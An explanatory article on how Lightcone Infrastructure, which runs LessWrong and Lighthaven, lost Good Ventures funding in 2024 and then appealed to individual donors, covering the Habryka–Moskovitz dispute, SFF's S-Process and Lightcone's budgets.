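# Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal to individual donors after Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024

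## How Lightcone was funded before the 2024 decision

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs the discussion site LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a conference campus called Lighthaven. Its head, Oliver Habryka, started it in 2017 as a team to revive LessWrong, a declining site about human reasoning whose readers had worried early about advanced AI. The team adopted its current name after its work expanded beyond the website. Lightcone was funded mostly by a few large grants, and much of that money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, including Lightcone's, and later that year Lightcone asked its readers to cover the shortfall.

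AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, developed partly outside universities, and for years its researchers shared much of what they knew through conversation. Habryka estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed 200 hours or more with the public material to grasp the field, if it was possible at all. By 2020, he thinks, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts was enough. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, rated the field's teaching materials at 0.1 out of 10 before the AI Alignment Forum and 3 out of 10 after it. Some work appeared only on the forum, including *What Failure Looks Like*, an essay by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who also had his own blog.

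The venue came out of interviews with LessWrong users. They repeatedly said they lacked collaborators and quick, detailed feedback, which new website features would not fix. So Lightcone rented offices in Berkeley, where it housed small research groups and lent space to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. It then bought an old hotel for $16.5 million and spent roughly $6 million more converting it into Lighthaven. The campus has many nooks that seat a few people each, because Habryka wanted conferences where people talk in small groups instead of standing in hallways. Outside organisations pay to hold events there, which gives Lightcone income that LessWrong mostly does not.

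Open Philanthropy, which evaluated Lightcone for Good Ventures, had its own evidence that LessWrong mattered. In 2020 it surveyed about 200 people who it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks and asked what had helped them get there. It weighted the answers by how much good it expected each person to do, then compared the results with each group's budget. By this measure, LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Only SPARC, a programme run mostly by volunteers, did better, at $9.

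Those figures are rough and biased in LessWrong's favour. Open Philanthropy invited people who had gone on to do work it admired, so the sample probably missed people the site had put off or misled. The figures are also averages, and because unpaid users write most of LessWrong, an extra dollar for the staff may achieve much less than the average dollar did. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, raised both problems and still judged the site's record strongly positive.

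### From a recommendation to a payment

Lightcone could not simply apply to Good Ventures, which accepts no unsolicited requests. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the foundation has no employees of its own and relies on Open Philanthropy's staff. The arrangement is an old one. Open Philanthropy began, as GiveWell (2017) recounts, as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017. (It took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025.)

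A grant went through these stages:

1. Open Philanthropy chose a field to work in, judging it by its importance, by how far others neglected it and by whether money could achieve anything there. Lightcone's field was the building up of a community of people working on global catastrophic risks.
2. A grantmaker in that field investigated Lightcone and recommended a sum.
3. Good Ventures decided whether to award it.
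4. If it did, Open Philanthropy's staff saw to the payment.

Open Philanthropy's staff do nearly all of the work, but the money belongs to the donors. In ordinary times an outsider could easily miss this, because the donors let a great deal through on trust. Under a 2016 rule, Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, were to understand and support the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. For at least 90 per cent, they were to find it easy to imagine agreeing if they knew more. A programme officer could therefore recommend many grants that Tuna had never examined closely, although the donors could stop delegating these decisions.

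Open Philanthropy also advises other donors and runs funds that pool their money, so a grantmaker convinced of Lightcone's merits could in principle seek funding for it from a source other than Good Ventures. In practice, Tuna and Moskovitz funded most of the grantmaking. They also paid Open Philanthropy's running costs and held two of the four seats on each of its two boards, both of which Tuna chaired. Good Ventures could also give without a recommendation, and had paid for research on psychedelics and Alzheimer's disease that Open Philanthropy never put forward.

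In 2023 Good Ventures paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, including $155 million to charities and projects that GiveWell had picked, and only about $4 million in independent grants for its other interests. Lightcone relied heavily on Good Ventures, though its grant was a tiny part of the foundation's spending. The 2023 grant, $2.96 million over two years, was about half of one per cent of the $575 million. At roughly $1.5 million a year, it was also about half of what Lightcone then needed to raise annually.

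### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Lightcone's other lasting institutional supporter was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In SFF's S-Process, short for "simulation process", several evaluators judge the same applications and the funder decides how far to rely on each of them, rather than receiving a single verdict from a permanent staff of grantmakers. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round with twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders.

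Each recommender draws a curve for every application, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve falls as the organisation gets more money, until more would be of no use. Only the proportions matter, so multiplying all of a recommender's numbers by ten changes nothing. The recommenders then debate and revise their curves. Meanwhile, Tallinn draws curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values giving each one a first dollar to allocate, and each dollar after that. Software combines the two sets of curves by simulating many ways of delegating the money, and calculates an amount for each applicant. Tallinn can adjust the result, and can also fund organisations that the process passed over.

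The S-Process favours an applicant that one recommender badly wants to fund over one that everybody finds acceptable. Suppose six recommenders direct $1 million each. Five think Lightcone is decent but have better uses for their money, while the sixth ranks it first. A majority vote would leave Lightcone with nothing, but under the S-Process the sixth recommender can still send it several hundred thousand dollars. The drawback is that an applicant can receive money over other recommenders' objections. In the 2024 round, the Charter Cities Institute received a recommendation of $119,000 although at least two recommenders had publicly disowned it. SFF also tried an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves, and this was the source of the entire $97,000 for The Future Society, an AI governance group.

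This design was more favourable to Lightcone than Open Philanthropy's, since no single sceptic could block a grant. However, recommenders must recuse themselves from judging applicants with whom they have personal or professional ties, and Lightcone has many such ties. Habryka estimates that around half of recommenders have had to recuse themselves from its applications. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Habryka himself among that round's recommenders.

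Lightcone also wrote the application that runs the S-Process and developed the algorithms with SFF. By late 2024 the system had distributed more than $100 million over five years, some of it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another funder of work on AI risk. Habryka's best guess is that the S-Process roughly doubled the good this money did, and he is more confident of a gain of at least 20 to 30 per cent. Lightcone helped build the tool he is assessing, and there is no control group to test his estimate against.

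SFF was too small to replace Good Ventures across the whole field. Its 2024 round came to $19.9 million, about a thirtieth of what Good Ventures had paid on Open Philanthropy's advice the year before. But SFF could be as important as Good Ventures to a single organisation of Lightcone's size. In its first round of 2023, SFF recommended $1.73 million for Lightcone.

### The grants of 2022 and 2023

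In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone totaling $4.5 million over two years. The grants were for general support, so Lightcone could decide how to spend the money. The grant description mentioned both the Berkeley offices and LessWrong.

The next award was smaller. Good Ventures' grant entry, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, dates it to October 2023 and lists a total of $2.96 million, again over two years. Open Philanthropy allocated $2.59 million of this to LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did, a last payment that gives an organisation time to adjust when a funder leaves.

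The larger part comes to about $1.3 million a year. LessWrong had cost about $1.2 million in the year to mid-2023, so Open Philanthropy was now paying for little more than the website. Lightcone would have to find other funders for the campus and its grantmaking tools.

According to Habryka, Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy for money for Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to let donors other than Tallinn use the same kind of process. After about six months of delay, he says, Open Philanthropy told him that it would fund nothing outside LessWrong, and it had never asked what the other projects would cost. He largely stopped working on Lightspeed as a result, though he allowed that it was "not a crazy decision" to think Tallinn better placed to pay for such things. The grant record confirms the outcome, but his complaint about how Open Philanthropy handled the request is harder to check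 because only his side of these exchanges is public in any detail.

Open Philanthropy began withdrawing from part of Lightcone's work eight months before Good Ventures announced its decision in June 2024. Habryka has since argued that Lightcone lost its funders for reasons mostly unrelated to the value of its work. That may well be true of LessWrong, which Open Philanthropy's staff continued to rate highly. It fits the rest of Lightcone less well, because the evaluators had already lost interest in that work and the announcement only completed their withdrawal.

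### A smaller Lightcone

Lightcone had already lost another large funder by the time of the exit grant. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022, and Lightcone later paid a legal settlement arising from the bankruptcy. According to Habryka, Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, mostly in 2023.

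Part of that drop came from a hotel renovation nearing its end. Lightcone had spent about $10.5 million in the year to mid-2023, including $6.25 million on the renovation and $2.25 million on rented offices and other housing. The renovation raised the property's value by roughly $3.2 million. Lightcone closed the offices in 2023 and had finished most of the renovation. For the following year, it budgeted $1.6 million for nine core staff, $1 million for interest on the campus loan, $700,000 to finish the renovation and another $700,000 for upkeep and software. It expected $1 million in rent, so it needed to raise the remaining $3 million.

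Lightcone could hire more slowly or put off repairs, but it owed about $1 million a year in interest on the Lighthaven loan regardless of how much donors gave. Tallinn, who had made the loan, was both Lightcone's largest creditor and the source of its most dependable grants.

Donations from individuals kept Lightcone running through the year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1 million each. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000, and Habryka put in about $300,000 of his own at the end of the year. Support was narrow, since two people gave the equivalent of two-thirds of the annual budget. McCaleb had already been one of the funders in SFF's second round of 2021, in which Habryka served as a recommender.

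## What Good Ventures decided, and the dispute over its reasons

On 14 June 2024 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced changes to Good Ventures' funding on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Good Ventures would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" (parts of the areas it supported), and by default it would enter no new causes in the near term. The foundation expected to keep increasing its grants in the areas it already funded. It estimated that the work it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area.

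Good Ventures attributed the decision to its leaders' limited time and energy. It said it had added causes quickly while trying to raise its giving to a rate that would eventually use up its money, and had not allowed for how much work each cause would create for its leaders. It now wanted a shorter list of strategies on which they felt "more bought in". It apologised to the grantees, whom it had already told, and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

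Leaders who feel less bought in to some work presumably have some opinion of its value. Moskovitz later explained that he generally thought the dropped areas were valuable "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes, but that he lacked the conviction to spend his own attention on some of them. So the grantees had failed to win over two donors who could not look closely at each of them, rather than failed an evaluation.

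Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas losing funding, as the forum post *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* noted later that year. Forum users pieced one together, naming wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, research on "digital minds" (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally) and, less confidently, gene editing. Rethink Priorities, a research group that had received some of this money, confirmed the exit from farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Habryka added the area that concerned Lightcone, "rationality community building", which means supporting the people who gather around LessWrong and its ideas about clear thinking. Moskovitz declined to discuss specific decisions because more detail would give people more to attack. He later said he had meant attacks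 from effective altruists, who wanted to debate which work the cuts should cover.

### A small cut for Good Ventures and a large one for Lightcone

Five per cent of what Good Ventures paid out on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023 is about $29 million. The foundation could have dropped nineteen grantees like Lightcone, each receiving about $1.5 million a year, and stayed under its 5 per cent figure. For Lightcone, though, $1.5 million was about half the money it had to raise.

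The harm from a cut like this depends on its size relative to the grantees' budgets rather than the funder's. Moskovitz remarked that insect welfare and digital minds took little money. A field that small can easily come to rely on one foundation, so an amount that is negligible to the foundation can be most of the field's income.

The 5 per cent figure also left out grants that Good Ventures would now never start making. Berger gave the example of digital minds, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore as a possible new focus area. He also warned that the bar would be higher for any grant likely to take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so the effects reached beyond the sub-causes on the unpublished list. Habryka was confident that a survey of the staff would find them expecting a "huge shift", with a fair part of their most valuable grants out of reach. Berger expected his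 staff to disagree about how much was lost to the new constraints. He agreed that the loss was "non-trivial" but called "huge" a judgement call. Moskovitz wrote that those grants were of course out of reach for now, because the staff had no other donors to send them to.

### The charge of a blacklist

In the thread under Berger's post, Habryka called the policy a blacklist of "specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might arrive at while pursuing the same aims as the donors, rather than a cut in the number of Good Ventures' priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which the foundation was keeping as a priority, yet it apparently still could not get a grant. Habryka knew of the policy from an email he had received and from second-hand accounts.

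In his appeal to LessWrong's readers in late 2024, he wrote more specifically that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for a project that did "almost any amount" of rationality community building, even if that was a fraction of its work and there was a strong case for funding the project on other grounds. He found the exact limits confusing and thought the funders were still working them out, but Lightcone seemed "solidly out".

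Moskovitz at first took the word "blacklist" as an accusation of lying, since Good Ventures had described a reduction in priorities, but his explanation confirmed much of the charge. He had first tried to pick out the troublesome grants one by one, with "a scalpel", but he could not predict well enough from his impressions at the time of a grant which ones he would regret. He could not get to know everyone in the community, he had disagreed with the results too often to trust by default, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. So he had used "broad strokes", knowing that he would forgo some value. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

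Habryka thought this a reasonable summary. He said he would not have called Berger's announcement a lie, though it could have been plainer about the blacklist. By the end, the two men disagreed here mainly about wording. Good Ventures turned Lightcone away because of the community it belonged to, without considering its work on AI risk. According to Eli Rose, Open Philanthropy never made its own decision about renewing the grant. The exact terms of the rule are less certain, because "almost any amount" is Habryka's paraphrase of a policy whose limits he said were unclear to him.

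### Reputation and the other costs

Moskovitz's motives are less clear. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that the donors did not think the work was valuable and Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also guessed that the donors had strong opinions about anything that might damage their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might create more problems for them. Moskovitz rejected the first guess and called the second "basically right", adding that the problems affected the wider movement as well as him and Tuna.

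Many readers took this as an admission that the motive was public relations. Moskovitz withdrew his agreement, saying that everyone had misunderstood what he was affirming. He had read the words after "or" as referring to more than reputation, and had been pleased to see someone make that point. Habryka replied that he had never meant only public relations. Moskovitz, by then frustrated, said that speaking up at all had been a mistake.

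Moskovitz thought "PR risk" was an unnecessarily narrow way to see the problem. Energy, attention, stress and political influence were all more finite for him than money. He gave the example of his national political work, which he believed in enough to continue even though it made him anxious about retribution. He also cited insect welfare. He had thought for a long time about whether to fund it instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, and nobody had yet convinced him. The sums were small, but the number of little areas like it kept growing, and he would rather see someone who felt strongly about them take over. He had put off acting on this "for a really long time, until it became too much".

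Elsewhere in the thread, Moskovitz said that Good Ventures had pulled back from areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". This explains the cuts better than concern for reputation alone. One forum user observed that most of the bad press about effective altruism over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures was going to keep. A donor who cared only about headlines would probably not have kept funding AI safety while dropping shrimp welfare. Moskovitz accepted the trouble that AI safety brought him because he believed in the work.

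Reputation was still a good part of the pain. In the comment he partly withdrew, Moskovitz had complained that work on digital minds leads people to think that fears about AI are only about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later said that this example was not about reputation. It concerned the public's view of a field he funds rather than his own reputation, but most people would still call that public relations.

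In his late 2024 appeal, Habryka gave potential donors a narrower explanation than the one Moskovitz had offered him in a thread that June. Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything that would do unacceptable damage to Moskovitz's reputation, but he left out the stress, lack of time and lack of conviction that Moskovitz had cited.

### Decoupling, and responsibility for a grant

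Moskovitz also objected to the rationality community in particular. Its members prize "decoupling", which means judging a person's idea or work apart from their other views and associations, so someone with repugnant opinions on one subject can still get a hearing on another. Moskovitz thought this had become a kind of purity test, in which the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both contrarian and true. He wrote that if rationalists wanted freedom in how they used money, they should find funders who sincerely shared this ideology.

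Habryka denied wanting freedom to do as he liked. He wanted Good Ventures to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, and he thought that not dismissing people was very different from inviting them in. Another forum user, Nathan Young, wondered if Moskovitz was thinking of Manifest, a conference held at Lighthaven, and objected that it was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz answered that it was rationalists whose decoupling norms made room for such things, "even in 'guest' spaces". He added that he could not control which norms effective altruists chose, only whether he fuelled them.

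Moskovitz felt responsible for whatever his money supported. He no longer wanted to find out that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. Using an intermediary would not have helped. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker so that he could tell critics the choices were out of his hands, and his team had told him that this was naive.

He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people there reviled Moskovitz's philanthropy for supporting Boudin, although Moskovitz had not even voted for him. The only link was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this had helped only slightly.

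Habryka thought that a donor could give to good things without defending each of them, much as other billionaires buy yachts without explaining why. The Boudin case counts against him, because critics did blame the donor, and for a very indirect connection. His argument about the purpose of a discussion site was stronger. He wrote that he had found many people on LessWrong despicable himself, but that a host's job is to let readers form their own judgement, and that almost any forum that works will give space to people its creators cannot stand. If he is right, Lightcone would have had to run a different sort of site to satisfy Moskovitz, because running LessWrong better would not have been enough.

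They also disagreed about whether this openness attracts other donors or drives them off. Habryka said the stranger research played a major part in how Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb came to direct their money. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as his own list of causes grew, and he believed the two were related. He suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how people whose support he might want react to such ideas. Habryka can name actual donors, but nobody can count those who looked at the movement and stayed away, so Moskovitz could be right without being able to show it.

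### What Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend

In spring 2025 Habryka took his criticism further in a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. As a result, he said, a good project now had to be *obviously* unlikely to embarrass anyone, not just unlikely to.

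Suppose a grantmaker has ten good projects and is sure that all ten are harmless, but can explain only two of them to the donors. She will probably drop any of the other eight that might look bad at a glance. So the donors' lack of time can stop grants they would have approved if they had heard the case for them.

Remarks by Berger and Moskovitz lend some support to Habryka's explanation. Around March 2024, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved and that their views would now influence some decisions the staff had recently been making alone. Moskovitz told Habryka that having the time to evaluate Lightcone himself was "precisely the problem". He also accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff, which he had not intended and would try to reduce, but he was trusting Habryka's reading of their feelings and offered no evidence of his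 own. However, Berger had identified Tuna as the one more interested in engaging, and Habryka hardly mentions her in his explanation.

Habryka's claim that Moskovitz's worries began in mid-2023 is less convincing. If they did, they could explain Open Philanthropy's partial withdrawal from Lightcone that October. But in June 2024 Habryka had explained some of the withdrawal differently. He wrote that he had a strong sense the grantmakers considered his work on funding tools a waste of time and money, which would be an ordinary judgement about merit.

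Telleen-Lawton (2025), in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, cautioned that the episode was "pretty one sided". The hosts had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead. Moskovitz had by then deleted his forum account, so his comments from the 2024 argument now appear there without his name. Habryka was also far from neutral. He had lost a grant, and he had told Moskovitz during that argument that he thought the combined grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world".

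### What Good Ventures reopened in 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures had reversed part of its decision. It was now open to recommendations on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy and futurism, which deal with humanity's long-term prospects. Berger hoped to set out clearer limits later. He did not think the change was huge in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors and could direct promising projects to them.

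The reversal makes it hard to believe that Good Ventures had permanently ruled out these subjects as too embarrassing. Moskovitz had used digital minds as an example of work that created problems for the movement, and policy work tied to one side of politics is risky for a donor already anxious about retribution. Berger gave no reason for the change, but the donors may have become more convinced or had more attention to spare.

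He also did not mention rationality community building. In December 2025 Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone. The 2024 decision had applied only to Good Ventures' money, so if he was right, Coefficient Giving's work with other donors had not yet given Lightcone another route to funding. He expected Lightcone to depend mainly on private individuals through at least 2026.

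## Lightcone's shortfall and its appeals to donors

Good Ventures was the second large funder Lightcone had lost in two years. In a very rough calculation in Lightcone's November 2024 appeal, Habryka divided its 2022 funding equally among the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. The first two no longer funded Lightcone. SFF still did, but half of whatever it recommended for Lightcone now went towards an old debt, which reduced its contribution from a third of the 2022 total to a sixth.

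The debt came from the FTX bankruptcy. FTX's estate sued Lightcone, and by Habryka's account Lightcone returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent the equivalent of another 15 per cent on legal fees. Tallinn and an associated body, the Survival and Flourishing Corp., advanced Lightcone $1.7 million of later grants for the settlement. If SFF recommends $1 million for Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay $500,000 and count the rest as repayment. This would continue until the repayments total $1.29 million, so SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million before Lightcone received full grants again. Tallinn chose to recover less than the full advance because he thought the lower figure fairer.

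Habryka's "sixth" overstates the lasting damage, since the withholding ends once Lightcone has repaid the $1.29 million. The figure also excludes recusals at SFF, which reduce the recommended grant before any withholding. If twelve recommenders would each send Lightcone $100,000 but half must recuse themselves, the recommendation falls from $1.2 million to $600,000, and the withholding then cuts the payment to $300,000. But recusals were already limiting SFF's grants before 2022, so they don't explain the drop since then.

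Lightcone had never applied to the Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, or to its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, because Habryka had a conflict of interest. He had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time for five years helping to run the Long Term Future Fund.

### The $3 million target

Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank when it published the appeal. It forecast the following budget for the next twelve months:

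| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six core staff | $1.4 million |
| Lighthaven upkeep, including venue staff and property tax | $1.6 million |
| One year's interest on the Lighthaven loan | $1 million |
| Software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| Hosting and software subscriptions | $120,000 |
| **Total costs** | **$4.45 million** |
| Expected Lighthaven income | −$2.55 million |
| **Ordinary shortfall** | **$1.9 million** |
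| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1 million |
| **To raise** | **$2.9 million** |

Lightcone had negotiated to postpone an interest payment from November 2024 to March 2025, so it owed $2 million in interest within one year. Habryka thought that missing those payments would lead to something close to bankruptcy. He estimated that dismissing the specialised software staff and a third of the core team would cut spending by only about 20 per cent. The first million dollars from donors would keep Lightcone going until May 2025, the second until the next interest payment in November, and the third until the end of the year.

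The campaign had raised just over $2.1 million when it closed in January 2025, with another $100,000 to $200,000 likely to follow. Habryka had expected Lightcone to shut down or make very deep cuts if it raised less than $2 million.

Lightcone Infrastructure's next appeal, in December 2025, included accounts for the year. Lighthaven had cost $3.6 million and earned $3.2 million, so it needed $400,000 from donors, although Habryka had hoped it would break even. LessWrong and the other projects used $1.7 million, and the deferred interest was another $1 million. Together these came to $3.1 million, almost exactly what Lightcone received in donations over the year.

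The campaign alone had not covered Lightcone's shortfall. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave money in mid-2025, which allowed Lightcone to pay the deferred interest without borrowing against a building it owned next door. Habryka doubted that the EA Infrastructure Fund would give again, because its leadership was changing and he expected the new leaders to worry more about their reputation.

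### The argument for giving

Habryka argued that other donors should not count a large funder's departure against Lightcone, though they might reasonably wonder what had prompted it. As far as he could tell, people at Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Future Fund had come to think more highly of Lightcone's work, and "mostly non-epistemic factors" prevented them from funding it. Large funders usually take the best opportunities before smaller donors can, but if Habryka was right, they had left a very good one.

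In a comment under the appeal, Rose praised LessWrong's record and wrote that readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options for donating. But he wasn't sure whether Open Philanthropy would have renewed its support, or at what level, if Good Ventures had not narrowed its giving, and he had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. Donors could infer that Open Philanthropy might have kept funding LessWrong, but not that it would have funded the whole organisation.

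Habryka also argued that people who had benefited from LessWrong or Lighthaven should help pay for them. He wrote that large philanthropists tend to know such projects only through "long chains of deference". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 on roughly this principle. He chose an amount that would reasonably fund at least the website if everyone who used it followed a similar rule. Greenblatt thought any money beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid large cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

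### What the surveys can support

For evidence of impact, Habryka cited Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey and a second one from 2023, which had about 350 respondents. Open Philanthropy asked them about a long list of possible influences by name, then had them pick their top four. Habryka divided the number of mentions by his estimates of what each project had spent between 2020 and early 2023:

| Project | Mentions | Approximate annual budget | Mentions per $1 million spent |
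|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 |

Lightcone's lead is too small to mean much. Its 55 mentions combine 40 of LessWrong with 15 of its other work, and Open Philanthropy had rounded each count to the nearest five. The true total could be as low as 51, which would put Lightcone behind 80,000 Hours. Some respondents may also have been counted twice because they named both LessWrong and Lightcone's other work. But Habryka left out 45 mentions of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, much of which is on LessWrong, the site he founded. Habryka called the exercise "an abuse of numbers" and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives by this narrow measure.

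Rose found the method broadly sensible and the sample large enough, although the second survey, like the first, was biased towards people LessWrong had helped. He also suspected that the benefit of extra money fell more steeply at LessWrong than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, though he called this "a very made-up number". Even a factor of three would matter far more than the difference between 6.8 and 6.4.

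Habryka gave his best reply to this when a reader said new features might be making the site worse. He wrote that the original LessWrong had moderators, working servers and people fixing bugs, but declined surprisingly quickly without serious development, partly because it missed the move to mobile phones. He thought the current site would die within three or four years if work slowed greatly. He also posted screenshots to show that its pages had become less cluttered over the past year. The reader came away more optimistic about paying for the team.

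This history is a reason to keep some developers, but donors can't use it to work out how many. The value of an extra dollar also doesn't fall smoothly when an organisation is close to bankruptcy. A gift that keeps Lightcone open helps preserve everything it does. Once Lightcone has enough to stay open, further gifts pay for a new hire or feature, and Rose's doubts apply more strongly to those.

### Objections to the budget and to Lightcone

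One commenter asked why Lightcone did not halve its salaries, since $1.4 million for six people came to about $230,000 each. Habryka answered that pay had already averaged about half its usual level for the previous six to eight months, and that he had given up his own entirely. The $230,000 also included payroll taxes, insurance, food and office space. Normal salaries averaged around $190,000, with a median of about $160,000, because Lightcone aimed to pay 70 per cent of what its staff could confidently expect in industry. Habryka thought he would lose people if he kept pay at the reduced level. He agreed with the commenter that Lighthaven could charge more, and expected to raise its prices.

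Another reader calculated that donors were paying about $1,000 a year for each serious LessWrong user, and gave $200 with some reluctance. The estimate used a figure of 4,000 users from a misleading graph. LessWrong had about 10,000 active users with accounts, so the same method gives about $400 per user. It also had roughly 230,000 monthly readers, most of whom never logged in. Advertising would have earned only about $40,000 a year, based on 20 million views at about $2 per thousand, while the site cost more than $1 million to run.

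Several people wanted to give to only one of Lightcone's projects. One valued the website and feared that most of his money would go to Lighthaven. Habryka told him this was "backwards", because the venue was close to paying for itself. It was close to covering its ordinary running costs, but not the deferred interest. In 2025 Lighthaven's operating loss and the deferred payment together took $1.4 million, or 45 per cent of the donations Lightcone spent, not counting the time core staff spent on the venue. Habryka said he could not separate the projects for donors because the same people worked on all of them, so a bad year for the venue could endanger the website.

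A commenter called Czynski, by contrast, would happily have funded Lighthaven but thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink and had drawn discussion away from independent blogs. Another user tested only the second claim, by counting comments on posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes both on his own site and on LessWrong. Over three months in early 2017, before LessWrong's relaunch, his posts received 284 comments on his own site. A series of 17 posts in 2020 received 259 there and another 349 on LessWrong. So LessWrong more than doubled the discussion without much reducing it on his own site, at least for this one popular writer, whose audience may have been growing anyway.

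The harshest criticism came from Mikhail Samin, another LessWrong user, whom Habryka quoted alongside supporters in the December 2025 appeal. Samin advised against donating. He wrote that Lightcone could use its resources in ways the community would not endorse, that he knew people who regretted their gifts, and that Habryka put personal conflicts above shared goals. Others who had dealt with Lightcone disagreed, including Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who gave $10,000 with his wife in 2024. He rated its standards of honesty and integrity as perhaps the highest in the field. Outsiders have little evidence about Habryka's character beyond such testimony.

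Samin also complained that LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends. Hosting and software subscriptions came to $120,000 of the $4.45 million budget, so anyone could keep the existing pages online cheaply. Most of LessWrong's cost is paying the people who moderate and develop it, and Samin and Habryka disagree about how many it needs.

### The second appeal

In December 2025 Lightcone asked for $3 million again. Because it had no deferred interest left to pay, it needed only about $2 million to continue as before. With $1.4 million it could survive by mortgaging the building next door, which would add about $70,000 a year in interest. If it raised less, Habryka expected to close Lightcone and sell Lighthaven. He would find somewhere to preserve LessWrong's content but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget. Lightcone had enough money in the bank for less than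 a month, and MATS, which had brought Lighthaven about $1.2 million in 2025, was moving its summer programme elsewhere.

SFF offered to add 12.5 per cent to the first $2.6 million of donations, up to $325,000. The rate was originally 25 per cent, but the FTX repayment halved it. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure*, a partly automated record, lists awards of $661,000 and $650,000 to Lightcone in SFF's 2025 round. The $650,000 is 25 per cent of $2.6 million, so it is probably the matching offer before the deduction for the repayment. Habryka expected that reaching the fundraising target would almost finish the repayment, after which Lightcone could receive SFF's grants in full.

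Lightcone added a closing total to its first appeal but had not added one to its second by June 2026. That month *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, its page on the donation site Every.org, showed a total of $1,457,155. Lightcone probably raised more, because large donors could also give by bank transfer or send cryptocurrency directly, and British, German and Swiss donors had their own channels. The Every.org gifts alone passed the survival threshold. With SFF's 12.5 per cent, they would come to about $1.64 million, short of the $2 million Lightcone needed to carry on as before.

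Lightcone survived, and in 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons, a platform through which people giving away at least $100,000 a year can share evaluators and split the cost of grants. Lightcone expected the first round to handle about $20 million and hoped to run another every three months. The platform keeps 3 per cent of the grants, or about $600,000 on a round of that size. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than Lightcone had said it needed from donors for 2026, though some of the money would have to pay for the platform.

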